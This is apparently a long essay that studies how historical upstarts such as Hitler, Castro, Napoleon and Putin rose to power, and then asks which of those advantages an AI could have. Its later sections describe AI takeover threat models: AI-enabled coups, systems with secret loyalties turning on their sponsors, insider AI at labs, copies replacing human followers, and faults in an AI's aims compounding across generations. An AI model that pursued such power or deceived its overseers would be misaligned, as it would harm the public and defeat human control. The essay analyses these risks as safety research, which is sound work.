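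In the table, a rise starts with the person's first organized bid for power, such as joining a rebel army or founding a party, and ends with control of the central government. The fourth column gives the year the person became a leading contender to rule the country, though choosing that year is a matter of judgement.

| Upstart | First organized bid | Control of the state | Leading contender from | Years from first bid | Years as leading contender |
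|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Yuanzhang, founder of China's Ming dynasty | 1352 | 1368 | 1363 | 16 | 5 |
| Cortés, Mexico | 1519 | 1521 | 1519 | 2 | 2 |
| Napoleon, France | 1793 | 1799 | 1796 | 6 | 3 |
| Lenin, Russia | 1903 | 1917 | 1917 | 14 | Under 1 |
| Hitler, Germany | 1919 | 1933 | 1930 | 14 | 3 |
| Mao Zedong, China | 1921 | 1949 | 1946 | 28 | 3 |
| Fidel Castro, Cuba | 1953 | 1959 | 1958 | 6 | 1 |
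| Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran | 1963 | 1979 | 1978 | 16 | 1 |
| The Taliban, Afghanistan (first rise) | 1994 | 1996 | 1995 | 2 | 1 |
| Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria | 2012 | 2024 | 2024 | 12 | Under 1 |

The median rise took 13 years from the first bid, but only a year and a half from when the upstart became a leading contender. Some starting dates are debatable. Lenin, for example, was already helping to run a revolutionary group in 1895, though counting from then would leave the median at 13. Counting from after an upstart's worst defeat makes more difference. Hitler's rise shortens from 14 years to eight if we count from 1925, when he refounded his party, and Castro's shortens from six years to just over two if we count from his return to Cuba in December 1956.

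All ten succeeded, so the table can't tell us how long a typical attempt lasts. Most end much sooner, in failure.

We would expect a long obscure phase and a short final one even if the growth rate never changed. A movement that grew at a constant percentage rate from 100 members to 500,000 in 13 years would have fewer than 100,000 for the first ten and a half years. Real rises were more abrupt than that. Al-Sharaa, for example, founded a jihadist group in 2012 and governed most of one Syrian province for years, then took Damascus in an offensive that lasted 11 days.

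Governments often acted during the obscure phase. The Shah of Iran deported Khomeini in 1964, and courts imprisoned both Hitler and Castro. But governments usually lost interest once the danger seemed to have passed, and made a sustained effort only when the upstart was strong. *Staat und NSDAP 1930–1932*, a collection of documents introduced by Schulz (1977), covers the German state's attempts to contain the Nazis in those years, including the April 1932 ban on the SA, the party's private army. By then the SA had about 400,000 men, and a new chancellor lifted the ban two months later.

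### Hitler's thirteen months in custody

An opposition window is a period in which incumbents could have stopped an upstart with modest effort. Hitler's lasted from November 1923, when police arrested him after his failed coup in Munich, until his release in December 1924.

By the time of Hitler's trial in 1924, the authorities knew a good deal about him. He had a previous conviction, and four policemen had died in his attempted coup. According to Linder's *The 1924 Trial of Adolf Hitler (the "Beer Hall Putsch Trial")*, the head of the Bavarian state police testified that Hitler had promised him a week before the coup that he would not attempt one. In court, Hitler took full responsibility, showed no regret and told the judges that his army was growing every day.

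Bavaria refused to send Hitler to the national court in Leipzig. Its prime minister, Eugen von Knilling, told a diplomat that he wouldn't be able to sleep at home if he handed the plotters to a court with Social Democrats on it. Knilling expected a death sentence, which he thought the government would have to commute. Instead, the Munich court gave Hitler five years, with the prospect of release after six months. German History in Documents and Images' *The Defendants in the Hitler-Ludendorff Trial (April 1, 1924)* describes five years as the legal minimum. A conviction needed the votes of four of the five judges, and the three lay judges would convict only if the court promised early release.

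The law also required the court to deport any foreigner guilty of high treason, and Hitler was an Austrian citizen. The judges decided that this rule couldn't apply to a man who thought and felt as German as he did. Koch, in *Anmerkungen zum Hitler-Prozess (1924)*, quotes a prominent criminal lawyer who said the same year that this was no longer justice but arbitrariness.

Keeping Hitler in prison for his full term would have taken only one cell and a few guards, but it was politically difficult. Much of Munich sympathized with him, and a severe sentence risked exposing the people who wanted it imposed. Bavaria's own leaders had been discussing how to replace the government in Berlin. They had also supported military training for Hitler's storm troopers, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and the court heard evidence about this only in secret. The defence lawyers offered to accept convictions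 without a fight if the government promised pardons.

The trial also helped Hitler directly. Koch notes that it made a local agitator known throughout Germany.

In the autumn of 1924 the authorities had another chance to stop Hitler. A court ordered his release from 1 October, but the police objected. The Evening Post's *Release of Hitler* (1924) reported that they accused him of helping to reorganize illegal groups from prison. He had 330 visitors there, according to the historian Peter Fleischmann, quoted in The Durango Herald, so he had the opportunity. Other antisemites were already speculating that he might lead a new movement in Bavaria, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Hitler Coming Out of Jail; New Anti-Jewish Push*. In September a senior Bavarian official said the government feared that Hitler might reunite the quarrelling nationalist factions all at once.

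Two months later the government was much less worried. Heinrich Held, who had replaced Knilling, thought people hardly mentioned Hitler's name any more, and the justice minister doubted that even Hitler could repair the movement. They had some evidence for this, since the alliance that included Hitler's followers had fallen from 6.5 percent of the vote in May 1924 to 3 percent in December.

Deporting Hitler had also become harder. Munich's police had asked about it in March, but in October the Austrian government refused to take him. It ordered its border guards to keep him out and intern him if he crossed, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Adolf Hitler, Leader of German Anti-Semites, Will Be Interned if He Returns*. Bavaria's highest court approved his parole on 19 December, and he left prison the next day.

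Koch thinks that a long or lifelong sentence would very probably have prevented the Second World War and the Holocaust. Had Hitler served all five years of the sentence he received, he would have been released in November 1928, a year before the slump that brought him millions of voters. But the party might not have survived that long without him. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler Gives a Speech upon the Reestablishment of the Nazi Party*, he brought many of his followers back together at a rally in February 1925, and the Bavarian government then banned him from speaking in public for two years.

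### Castro's amnesty and landing

Fidel Castro, a lawyer and a rich landowner's son, was running for the Cuban Congress in 1952 when Fulgencio Batista, a former president, seized power and cancelled the election. On 26 July 1953 Castro sent about 160 fighters against two army posts. Most of the fighters attacked the Moncada barracks in Santiago, which held about 400 soldiers. The attack failed, and soldiers killed dozens of the rebels, some after they had surrendered. Castro defended the attack at his trial, and the court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

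Batista released Castro in May 1955, after less than two years in prison. Castro had been open about his aims, and the state could easily have kept him and his few dozen companions on their prison island. But prisoners' relatives and opposition politicians were campaigning for an amnesty. Batista had recently won an election without a serious opponent and wanted to look like a legitimate president. He also no longer considered Castro a threat.

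Castro left for Mexico within weeks and began training a small force. Mexican police arrested him in June 1956 but let him go about a month later. That November he sailed for Cuba with 81 others on a yacht meant for 12. They landed two days late, after the uprising that was supposed to support them had failed. Three days later the army surprised them and killed, captured or scattered nearly all. About 20 regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains.

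The government had a second chance to stop Castro that winter, which probably mattered more than the amnesty. It reported his death without having found his body, and relaxed its pursuit. Hunting 20 men in the mountains would have tied up some patrols for months and might have failed, but the rebels were never that weak again. In January 1957, 22 of them captured an outpost held by 15 soldiers. In February Castro gave an interview to The New York Times, which proved he was alive and made him famous.

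Supporters in the cities then sent him recruits, weapons and money. Batista did not launch a major offensive until the summer of 1958, with about 10,000 soldiers against a few hundred guerrillas. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to fight for him, and the United States had stopped sending him arms. The offensive collapsed, the rebels moved into the lowlands, and Batista fled the country on 1 January 1959.

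### Correcting for hindsight

Knowing that Hitler and Castro later took power makes these decisions look more foolish than they were. The authorities had good reason to expect that both men would try again, but little reason to expect that they would succeed.

Governments deal with many such people, and most of them never gain power. On the day Hitler left prison, officials announced that Bavaria was also freeing the last leaders of Munich's 1919 soviet republic still in fortress detention, including the writer Erich Mühsam. None of them came near power again. Erich Ludendorff, a famous wartime general, stood trial with Hitler and was acquitted, but he won about 1 percent of the vote when he ran for president in 1925.

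Suppose that one imprisoned rebel in 1,000 would rule the country if released, and that a gifted speaker who has already led a revolt is ten times as likely to do so. If a government kept all such speakers in prison for four more years, it would hold 99 who would never take power for each one who would, and those 100 people would serve 400 extra years in total. Stopping Hitler would easily have justified that, but nobody in 1924 could have known that he would be so much worse than other extremists.

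Severity can also backfire. After the Easter Rising of 1916, the British army executed 15 Irish rebels over about ten days, and many people who had disapproved of the rising began to sympathize with them. Sinn Féin, which hadn't organized the rising, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats at the next general election.

This is a better excuse for Batista's amnesty than for the Munich court's ruling. Freeing political prisoners is a common way to calm a country, and it often works. The Munich judges ignored a law that required them to deport Hitler, and critics said so at the time. If the judges had applied the law, they would have removed him from German politics for a while without needing to foresee his career.

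### What sets the pace

The median rise took 13 years. Upstarts spent very little of that time thinking and most of it recruiting, travelling, earning trust and waiting for events. A faster mind would shorten some of these more than others.

Recruiting is slow partly because a speaker can be in only one place at a time. Even with Hitler's energy, his party held just 46 public rallies in Munich in the eleven months after it announced its programme, according to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns. An AI program could talk to thousands of people at once, but it would do so by running many copies, not by thinking faster. Listeners would still need time to make up their minds, and people often join demanding movements only after months of contact with members.

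Travel delays a rise less than it did for Cortés, since messages now arrive instantly, but fighters and equipment still take time to move. Gaining trust takes as long as other people want to watch someone before relying on them. Stalin took about seven years to go from General Secretary to dictator, and thinking faster would not have made his colleagues die or quarrel any sooner. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the wait for a crisis.

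Suppose a 13-year rise consists of one year of planning, five of recruiting and organizing, two of travel and fighting, and five of waiting. Thinking a hundred times faster would shorten it only to about 12 years. Recruiting and organizing ten times faster as well would shorten it to about seven and a half. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar result, because speeding up one part can't save more time than that part takes.

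Fast thinking would help most in the final phase, when each side must respond to the other's moves. In 2024 al-Sharaa's forces took one Syrian city after another before the army could form a new defensive line. An upstart that could plan its next move in seconds might win before its opponents agreed on what was happening.

Speed would have made little difference in these two cases, though. Bavaria had 13 months to decide what to do with Hitler, and Batista had almost 22 months to decide about Castro. Both governments had time to stop them and chose to release them. Speed is more useful against incumbents who are willing to act but need weeks to agree.

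## Incumbents who thought they could control an upstart

Eight years after a Munich court let Hitler out of prison early, President Paul von Hindenburg made him chancellor on the advice of conservatives who thought they could control him.

### Thirty days in January

At the start of 1933, many German newspapers wrote that Hitler was finished. Turner (2025) quotes their New Year articles in *A treinta días del poder*, the Spanish edition of a 1996 book about the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. The Social Democrats' paper headed its editorial "Rise and Fall of Hitler". A writer in the Berliner Tageblatt imagined telling his grandchildren about a certain "Adalbert Hitler", who had vanished.

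They had good reasons to think they could control Hitler. The Nazis had lost votes in the November 1932 election and were deep in debt. Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organization, had resigned in December after failing to persuade Hitler to compromise. Hindenburg had offered Hitler the vice-chancellorship that August, but Hitler would not accept anything less than full power.

Since 1930, chancellors had governed without a majority in parliament, using emergency decrees that needed Hindenburg's signature. The choice of chancellor therefore depended on Hindenburg, who was 85, and the few people he listened to. One was Franz von Papen, a nobleman who had been chancellor for six months in 1932. General Kurt von Schleicher, who had got him the job, then pushed him out and took his place. Papen wanted revenge and still had access to Hindenburg.

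On 4 January Papen secretly met Hitler at the house of a Cologne banker, Kurt von Schröder. In testimony reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, Schröder recalled that Hitler talked of removing all Social Democrats, Communists and Jews from leading positions, and that the two men agreed in principle to work together. So Papen knew what he was supporting. They hadn't settled who would be chancellor, but Papen told Hindenburg that Hitler no longer insisted on the post, according to a review of Turner's book in The New York Review of Books. Hindenburg let Papen continue the talks behind Schleicher's back.

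Schleicher expected parliament to vote him out when it met on 31 January. Hindenburg refused to dissolve it for him. Turner thinks that Schleicher could still have stayed in office until spring by asking for a longer recess, but that he lacked the "appetite for power". He resigned on 28 January, and Hitler took office two days later.

Turner blames a handful of men for this, while other historians give more weight to German traditions or to the conservative elite as a whole. In *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, Beck and Jones describe the historian Karl Dietrich Bracher's position, which falls between these. He thought the deadlock in parliament had structural causes, but that once it existed, the choices of a few individuals had far more effect than usual.

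Turner also argues that a military government could have kept Hitler out of power and prevented the Second World War. His reviewer doubts that the generals would have been so restrained. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't make Hitler's appointment look any more inevitable.

Hitler's main contribution in these weeks was to keep demanding the chancellorship. The same demand had brought his party close to ruin in 1932, and it succeeded in January 1933 because Papen needed him. Its success is therefore weak evidence of political genius.

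### What the sponsors wanted

The conservatives wanted an authoritarian constitution but had few voters. The German National People's Party, led by Alfred Hugenberg, won less than 9 percent of the vote in November 1932, about a quarter of the Nazis' share. Schleicher had long favoured what he called taming. He expected that in office the Nazis would have to share the blame for unpopular decisions and would become more moderate. The idea wasn't absurd, since Beck and Jones note that this had happened to the Social Democrats.

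The Nazis' decline made a deal more urgent. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the historian Peter Fritzsche argues that the conservatives couldn't risk Hitler ruining his party, because they would then have no popular support against the left.

| Sponsor | What he hoped for | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Papen | Revenge on Schleicher, and control of the cabinet as vice-chancellor | Lost his power over Prussia in April 1933; the SS killed his press chief in June 1934 |
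| Hindenburg | A right-wing government that wouldn't need his emergency decrees | Signed such decrees within days; died in August 1934 |
| Hugenberg | Control of economic policy | Resigned in June 1933, as his party dissolved itself |
| Schleicher | To keep Papen out, and to become defence minister | Got no post; the SS shot him in June 1934 |

When a fellow conservative warned him about Hitler, Papen answered that within two months they would have "pushed Hitler so far into a corner that he'll squeal".

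### Three posts

The new cabinet contained only two Nazis besides Hitler. Wilhelm Frick became interior minister, and Hermann Göring became a minister without a department and acting interior minister of Prussia, the state where about three fifths of Germans lived. Conservatives held the army, foreign affairs, finance and the economy. Papen was vice-chancellor and, as commissioner for Prussia, Göring's superior.

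*Hitler Becomes Chancellor*, from German History in Documents and Images, quotes a New York Times report that people generally saw Hitler as "a prisoner" of Papen, Hugenberg and the generals. But Time's *Hitler Into Chancellor* reported that Frick would run elections and the federal police and that Göring would have similar control in Prussia, so anyone who looked at the duties of each post instead of counting ministers could see the danger.

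The conservatives relied on four safeguards: their majority in the cabinet, Hindenburg's control over decrees, Papen's authority in Prussia, and the army.

The conservative majority in the cabinet was the first check on Hitler to fail, because those ministers agreed with much of what he proposed. Hugenberg objected to new elections, but according to The Weimar Republic's *January 1933*, an online timeline, Hitler won him over by promising that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the result. Hindenburg then dissolved parliament and, in early February, signed a decree restricting the press and public meetings.

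On 22 February about 50,000 men, mostly from the Nazis' SA and SS, became auxiliary police in Prussia. Papen could have objected, but Göring commanded the police. After a fire in the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed another decree, which let the government imprison people without trial and take over the other German states.

Even so, the Nazis won only 44 percent of the vote on 5 March and still needed Hugenberg's party for a majority. This hardly mattered by then, because they could arrest their opponents. Later that month parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliament or the president. Papen's influence had depended on Hindenburg's signature, which Hitler no longer needed.

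The army remained a possible check on Hitler. Hindenburg had the legal power to dismiss him until his own death, and the army might well have obeyed the order. But Hindenburg showed no wish to give it, and the defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, supported Hitler.

### Sieyès and his general

In 1799 Emmanuel Sieyès was the leading member of the Directory, the five-man executive of the French Republic. He wanted a new constitution with a stronger government, and he needed soldiers to back him if parliament resisted. His first choice, General Joubert, was dead, so he turned to Napoleon Bonaparte, who had just come back from Egypt.

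On 9 November the upper house of parliament, where Sieyès had allies, gave Bonaparte command of the troops in Paris. The next day Bonaparte nearly ruined the plan by speaking badly, and angry deputies in the lower house jostled him and shouted for his arrest. His brother Lucien, who presided over that house, saved him by telling the soldiers outside that deputies with daggers were terrorizing the rest, and the soldiers cleared the hall.

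Bonaparte, Sieyès and Sieyès's ally Roger Ducos became provisional consuls. Sieyès proposed a constitution with a well-paid head of state who would have little to do. Bonaparte refused the role. The constitution they completed in December made him First Consul, with the right to choose ministers, officers and most officials, while the other two consuls could only advise. Sieyès received a seat in the Senate and a country estate.

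Bonaparte went from a general recruited for a coup to ruler in about five weeks. Sieyès had planned the coup and knew far more about constitutions, but he had no troops of his own.

### A successor for Yeltsin

By 1999 Boris Yeltsin was ill and very unpopular, and his second and last term was ending. Prosecutors were investigating contracts for renovating the Kremlin. His daughter Tatyana Dyachenko, his former chief of staff Valentin Yumashev and a few others wanted a successor who would protect them.

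In 1997 Vladimir Putin protected his former patron Anatoly Sobchak, who had been mayor of St Petersburg, by helping him leave for Paris during a criminal investigation. As head of the security service, Putin also took President Boris Yeltsin's side against Russia's chief prosecutor. Yeltsin made him prime minister in August 1999, when about 2 percent of Russians wanted him as president. After apartment bombings and the start of a new war in Chechnya, his support rose above 40 percent by the end of November. Yeltsin resigned on 31 December, and Putin, as acting president, signed a decree the same day that protected Yeltsin from prosecution.

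Putin kept that promise, and Yeltsin lived undisturbed until his death in 2007. Other sponsors did worse, including the businessman Boris Berezovsky, whose television channel had attacked Putin's rivals. He quarrelled with Putin and fled abroad in 2000. Yeltsin's circle had judged Putin's personal loyalty correctly, but once he was president, nobody in it could make him share power or keep the political system as it was.

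### Why rulers prefer loyal mediocrities

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain the sponsor's problem in a mathematical model called "Dictators and Their Viziers". A vizier was a Muslim ruler's chief minister. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of them describes the model as a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for exact forecasts.

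The reasoning goes like this:

1. A ruler needs a vizier who can tell dangerous plotters from harmless ones.
2. A plotter may offer the vizier a reward for changing sides.
3. Changing sides pays if the plotter wins, but is disastrous if the plotter loses.
4. A vizier who can judge plotters well also knows when it is safe to betray the ruler.
5. The ruler may therefore be safer with a vizier who judges badly.

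Suppose that half of all plotters are strong enough to win. Joining a winner gains the vizier 10, and joining a loser costs 20. If the vizier's judgement of a plotter is right with probability *q*, then joining one who looks strong pays when

10*q* > 20(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above two thirds. A vizier who is right 60 percent of the time stays loyal, and one who is right 90 percent of the time betrays the ruler whenever a plotter looks strong. The best safe choice is someone right just under 67 percent of the time. If the ruler is weaker, so that 60 percent of plotters could win, the limit falls to 57 percent. Weak rulers, who most need good advice, can least afford a good adviser.

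Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, adds that loyalty depends on what else a subordinate could do. An able official has less reason to defend the present ruler if the next one would also employ him. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin find that repression makes the trade-off worse, because a ruler who has repressed people has more to lose from losing power and so cares more about loyalty and less about competence.

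These models fit Yeltsin's choice of Putin better than they fit the other two cases. Papen and Sieyès couldn't choose someone dull and loyal, because Papen needed millions of voters and Sieyès needed the respect of soldiers, and an upstart who had that support was dangerous. Bonaparte and Hitler also took power themselves, rather than betraying their sponsors to a plotter. Gehlbach describes a newer model, unfinished when he wrote, in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to take the ruler's place.

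The vizier model also assumes that a ruler knows how able the helper is, but a sponsor who underrates the helper accepts the danger without knowing it. Papen thought Hitler could draw crowds but not run a government, and Zinoviev and Kamenev similarly underrated Stalin.

### Bidding against a rival

Sponsors also take risks because they fear that a rival will recruit the upstart first. Suppose two rival politicians each score 3 if neither tries to recruit an upstart. If only one tries, that one scores 5 and the other scores 0. If both try, the upstart can demand more, and each scores 1. Each politician does better by trying, whatever the other does, so both try and score 1 instead of 3.

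Schleicher had opposed making Hitler chancellor, but in his own last days in the office he came to believe, wrongly, that Hindenburg was about to bring back Papen. On 29 January his ally General Kurt von Hammerstein told Hitler that the army would support him if necessary, and said he hoped Hitler would keep Schleicher as defence minister. This started a rumour that the army was planning a coup, which Papen used to hurry Hugenberg and Hindenburg into accepting the Hitler cabinet.

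A milder form of this happened in 1799. Sieyès couldn't wait for a more modest general because his fellow Director Paul Barras and some of the radical Jacobins were also interested in Bonaparte.

An upstart in this position can succeed if the incumbents fear each other more than they fear the upstart. It doesn't need to be stronger than they are or to deceive all of them.

### Where the established parties held together

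Sponsors who lost control are a sample selected on failure. In some other countries, incumbents faced a similar temptation and resisted it.

In *Defending Democracy*, the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia measured the danger to eleven European democracies between the wars by the largest share of seats that extremist parties held in parliament. Among the ten that didn't break down from within, the share was highest in Czechoslovakia and Finland, at about a third, and in Belgium, at just under a quarter. Capoccia studied these three and compared them with Germany and Italy.

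In Belgium, the new Rexist party of Léon Degrelle won 11 percent of the seats in May 1936, almost entirely with votes taken from the Catholic Party. Some Catholic politicians wanted an alliance with Degrelle, but their leaders refused. They formed a government with the Liberals and Socialists after King Leopold III called in the leaders of the parties' factions and pressed them to agree. In April 1937 Degrelle forced a by-election in Brussels and stood in it. The prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, stood against him with the support of every traditional party, and even the Communists withdrew. Van Zeeland won about four times as many votes as Degrelle, and the Rexists declined.

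Finland's elites at first made the same mistake as Germany's. From 1929 much of the establishment supported the Lapua Movement, which used violence against Communists and pushed parliament into banning their activities. Once the Communists were gone, most of the moderate parties turned against Lapua. When it began an armed revolt in 1932, President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud used the new emergency laws against it, the army's chief of staff supported him, and the government banned the movement. Svinhufvud then tried to create a tamer right-wing movement under his control, but his people lost control of it in less than a month.

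Czechoslovakia came closest to repeating Papen's plan. Right-wing members of the Agrarians, the country's largest party, wanted to bring Konrad Henlein's Sudeten German party into a new coalition as a junior partner with 15 or 20 seats. President Tomáš Masaryk could have banned the party before the 1935 election, but thought sitting in parliament would moderate it. Henlein's party won about two thirds of the Sudeten German vote and only one seat fewer than the Agrarians, which made it too big to be a junior partner. Masaryk, his successor Edvard Beneš and another Agrarian leader, Milan Hodža, kept it out of government until foreign powers broke up the country in 1938.

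Stricter laws alone don't explain the difference, because Germany also had laws against extremists. In Capoccia's account, the parties closest to the extremists gave up a chance at more power to stay with the other democratic parties, and the heads of state supported them. Democratic leaders also tried to win back the extremists' voters. Beneš, for example, toured the German-speaking regions, and the government promised Germans more public jobs and contracts.

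The German politicians of January 1933 had a harder task. Nazis and Communists together held 296 of the 584 seats, so the other parties couldn't have formed a majority even if they had all cooperated. They would have had to cooperate before the elections of 1932. Three successes are too few to show how often this strategy works. Belgium and Finland also faced smaller movements than Hitler's.

### Power that the sponsor can take back

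Belgium and Czechoslovakia kept their upstarts out of office. Sponsors can also sometimes remove an upstart after giving him office. In January 1886 the French politician Georges Clemenceau helped General Georges Boulanger become minister of war. Boulanger became so popular, and so eager for a confrontation with Germany, that he alarmed parliament. The next government, formed in May 1887, left him out and sent him to command troops in a provincial town. He later won several elections as an opposition candidate, but he no longer controlled soldiers, and in 1889 he fled to Brussels to avoid arrest.

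Boulanger had been in charge of the army, which was more than Hitler received in January 1933. But he held the post only as long as parliament supported the government, and he couldn't arrest the deputies who wanted him gone. Once Göring was given the Prussian police, he could arrest deputies who opposed him, which made it much harder to take the police away from him.

Sponsorship is most dangerous when the upstart gains control of force or appointments and can use it to stop the sponsors from reversing their decision. A legal right of dismissal helps only if somebody is willing to use it and armed men will obey. King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy, who made Benito Mussolini prime minister in 1922, was able to dismiss him and have him arrested in July 1943 because the army was still loyal to the crown. By then Mussolini had been in power for more than twenty years, and Allied troops had landed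 in Sicily.

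## Which of these ingredients an AI would have

Mussolini governed Italy because a king had appointed him, and he lost his post when the king dismissed him. Grace argues that most people's power depends on other people in much the same way. Two equally intelligent people in one country can have very different amounts of power, depending on whether anyone employs, pays, listens to or elects them. A very capable AI would also need society to grant it these forms of support, and society might grant it very few.

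### In law and in practice

AI systems have almost none of these ingredients in law. American and British courts have ruled that an AI can't be named as the inventor on a patent, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating one as a legal person. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for it.

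In practice, AI systems have rather more.

| | In law | In practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | An AI earns nothing | Its work brings in billions of dollars, which go to companies |
| Property | It can't own anything | It can spend from accounts that its users connect to it |
| Office | It can't hold one | It does part of the work of people who do |
| A vote | None | None |
| A hearing | It has no right to one | Hundreds of millions of people ask it for advice |

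AI systems come closest to full human standing in the last row. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude.

### Allies and followers

Cortés needed a strong faction that wanted his help. Judging by what people already pay for AI, an AI would have little trouble finding one. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. But Tlaxcala's leaders knew they were allying with Cortés, while an AI company's customers are only buying a service. They might object to losing it, but they haven't promised the AI anything.

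Human followers would be harder to get. AI systems persuade people well in short conversations, but nobody has shown that they can win the kind of commitment Joseph Smith or Asahara did. Grace imagines that AI systems without property or votes might present themselves as an oppressed minority, and plead their case so movingly that people willingly give them power.

An AI may need fewer human followers, though, because it can run many copies of itself at once. Castro took about a year and a half to get from 20 men to a few hundred, whereas a company with spare computers can start 300 more copies of an AI in minutes. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that launching a coup, invading a country or running Amazon now takes many willing people, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". With AI workers, the main limits would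 be money and computing power.

Copies of an AI wouldn't necessarily act as one group. A copy working for a bank follows the bank's instructions, and a copy that a developer uses to check other copies might report them. Copies also share weaknesses, so a developer who finds dangerous behaviour in one knows what to look for in the rest. Until capable robots are common, an AI would also need people for most physical work, including infantry combat.

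### Orders that people refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that replacing human followers with AI workers that obeyed a single person would remove an important check on coups. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders they think are illegal or wrong.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson gives the example of soldiers who took power in Ghana but eventually gave it back because so many other people were unhappy with their rule. Rulers with sufficiently capable AI could have replaced the people who wouldn't cooperate. Davidson also thinks a coup might need only a tenth of an automated army, if the rest did nothing. This fits Singh's view that coups depend on what each soldier expects the others to do.

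The report is mainly about people using AI, especially heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. It describes three dangers: AI workers that openly obey one leader, AI systems with a secret loyalty, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. All three require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the report appeared, and the first two also require governments and armies to use it widely. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of its AI, but only if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

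These people already have high positions, so the report gives little direct support to the idea that an AI could rise from nothing. But if AI workers could replace a president's supporters, they could also replace the supporters an AI would otherwise have to recruit. The report also considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal. The coup might succeed, and the systems might then take power from the leader, who would be in the position Papen was in with Hitler.

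The possibility of replacing people also helps answer one of Grace's objections, that much of the argument for an AI takeover would apply to large corporations too. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and have the property and legal standing that AI systems lack, yet they haven't taken over the world. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent. A corporation that replaced most of its staff with AI would lose some of that restraint.

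### A post inside an institution

AI systems already do much of the work inside the companies that make them. Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90 percent in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People still supervise this work, and writing code is different from deciding what to build.

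Claude's part in research is harder to measure. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude and human researchers each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

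Given these figures, the trusted insider is a better model for AI than the lone outsider. In 1919, Hitler had to find money, an audience and a place to speak, whereas an AI working inside a company already has computers, access to files and colleagues who rely on it. Insiders also succeeded far more often than outsiders in the coup data.

But an AI that writes code doesn't hold a position like a defence minister's. It has the files and some access to the people in charge, both of which Stalin used to gain power. It may also influence agendas when it prepares documents for a meeting. It usually can't appoint people or approve large payments, and Stalin's predecessor Krestinsky lost his post even though he had that kind of power.

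An AI company's work includes an unusual kind of appointment, making the next AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-offering document, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve AI. Anthropic warns that as AI improves AI, rare faults in an AI's aims could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

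Suppose an AI acts on a harmful aim in 1 percent of cases, and each generation makes such cases one and a half times as common in the next. After ten generations, the rate would be 58 percent. If developers halved the rate each time, it would fall to about 0.001 percent. The outcome depends on whether people can find and remove faults faster than AI systems pass them on, just as Stalin's majority depended on whether anyone corrected the bias in appointments.

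### Capital and hardware

Almost all the money that AI earns belongs to companies, so an AI can't save up as Carnegie did. It can sometimes get money informally. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, though its human creator looked after the funds. Nakamoto's bitcoins also show that someone can hold a fortune without a legal identity. But a capable AI needs chips, which are more expensive than the food Nakamoto needed.

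Lenin lived in a rented room in Zurich, while the most capable AI systems run in large data centres that use a lot of electricity and that people can enter and shut down. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars.

The reply is that most of the cost comes from training models and serving millions of customers, and running one copy costs far less. An AI inside a company also doesn't need to buy hardware, because its owners buy it. Dependence on hardware is therefore a much greater handicap for an AI on its own than for one that people want to keep running.

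### Time

An AI doesn't age, but developers replace their models often, so it may have less time than a person does. It may also have no reason to plan for decades. Grace notes that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may be limited demand for AI systems with very long-term goals. An AI that cared only about finishing today's work wouldn't wait fourteen years for a revolution. Critics reply that a goal a few years away could be enough reason to seek power, if an AI could gain it that quickly.

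AI systems are getting better at working steadily towards a distant goal. METR, a non-profit that tests them, estimates that the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to The Next Web. At that rate, going from one day's work to fourteen years' work would take about twelve doublings, or four years. But such measurements come mostly from software tasks with clear goals. A political career has no agreed test of success along the way, and much of it is spent waiting for other people to act.

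### Suspicion, inspection and shutdown

Many upstarts benefited because people underrated them, and no party that Hitler or Lenin opposed spent years preparing for their rise before they were born. AI companies, by contrast, publicly discuss the danger that their own products might take control. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four largest AI developers endorsed, for safety reasons, a slower pace of development.

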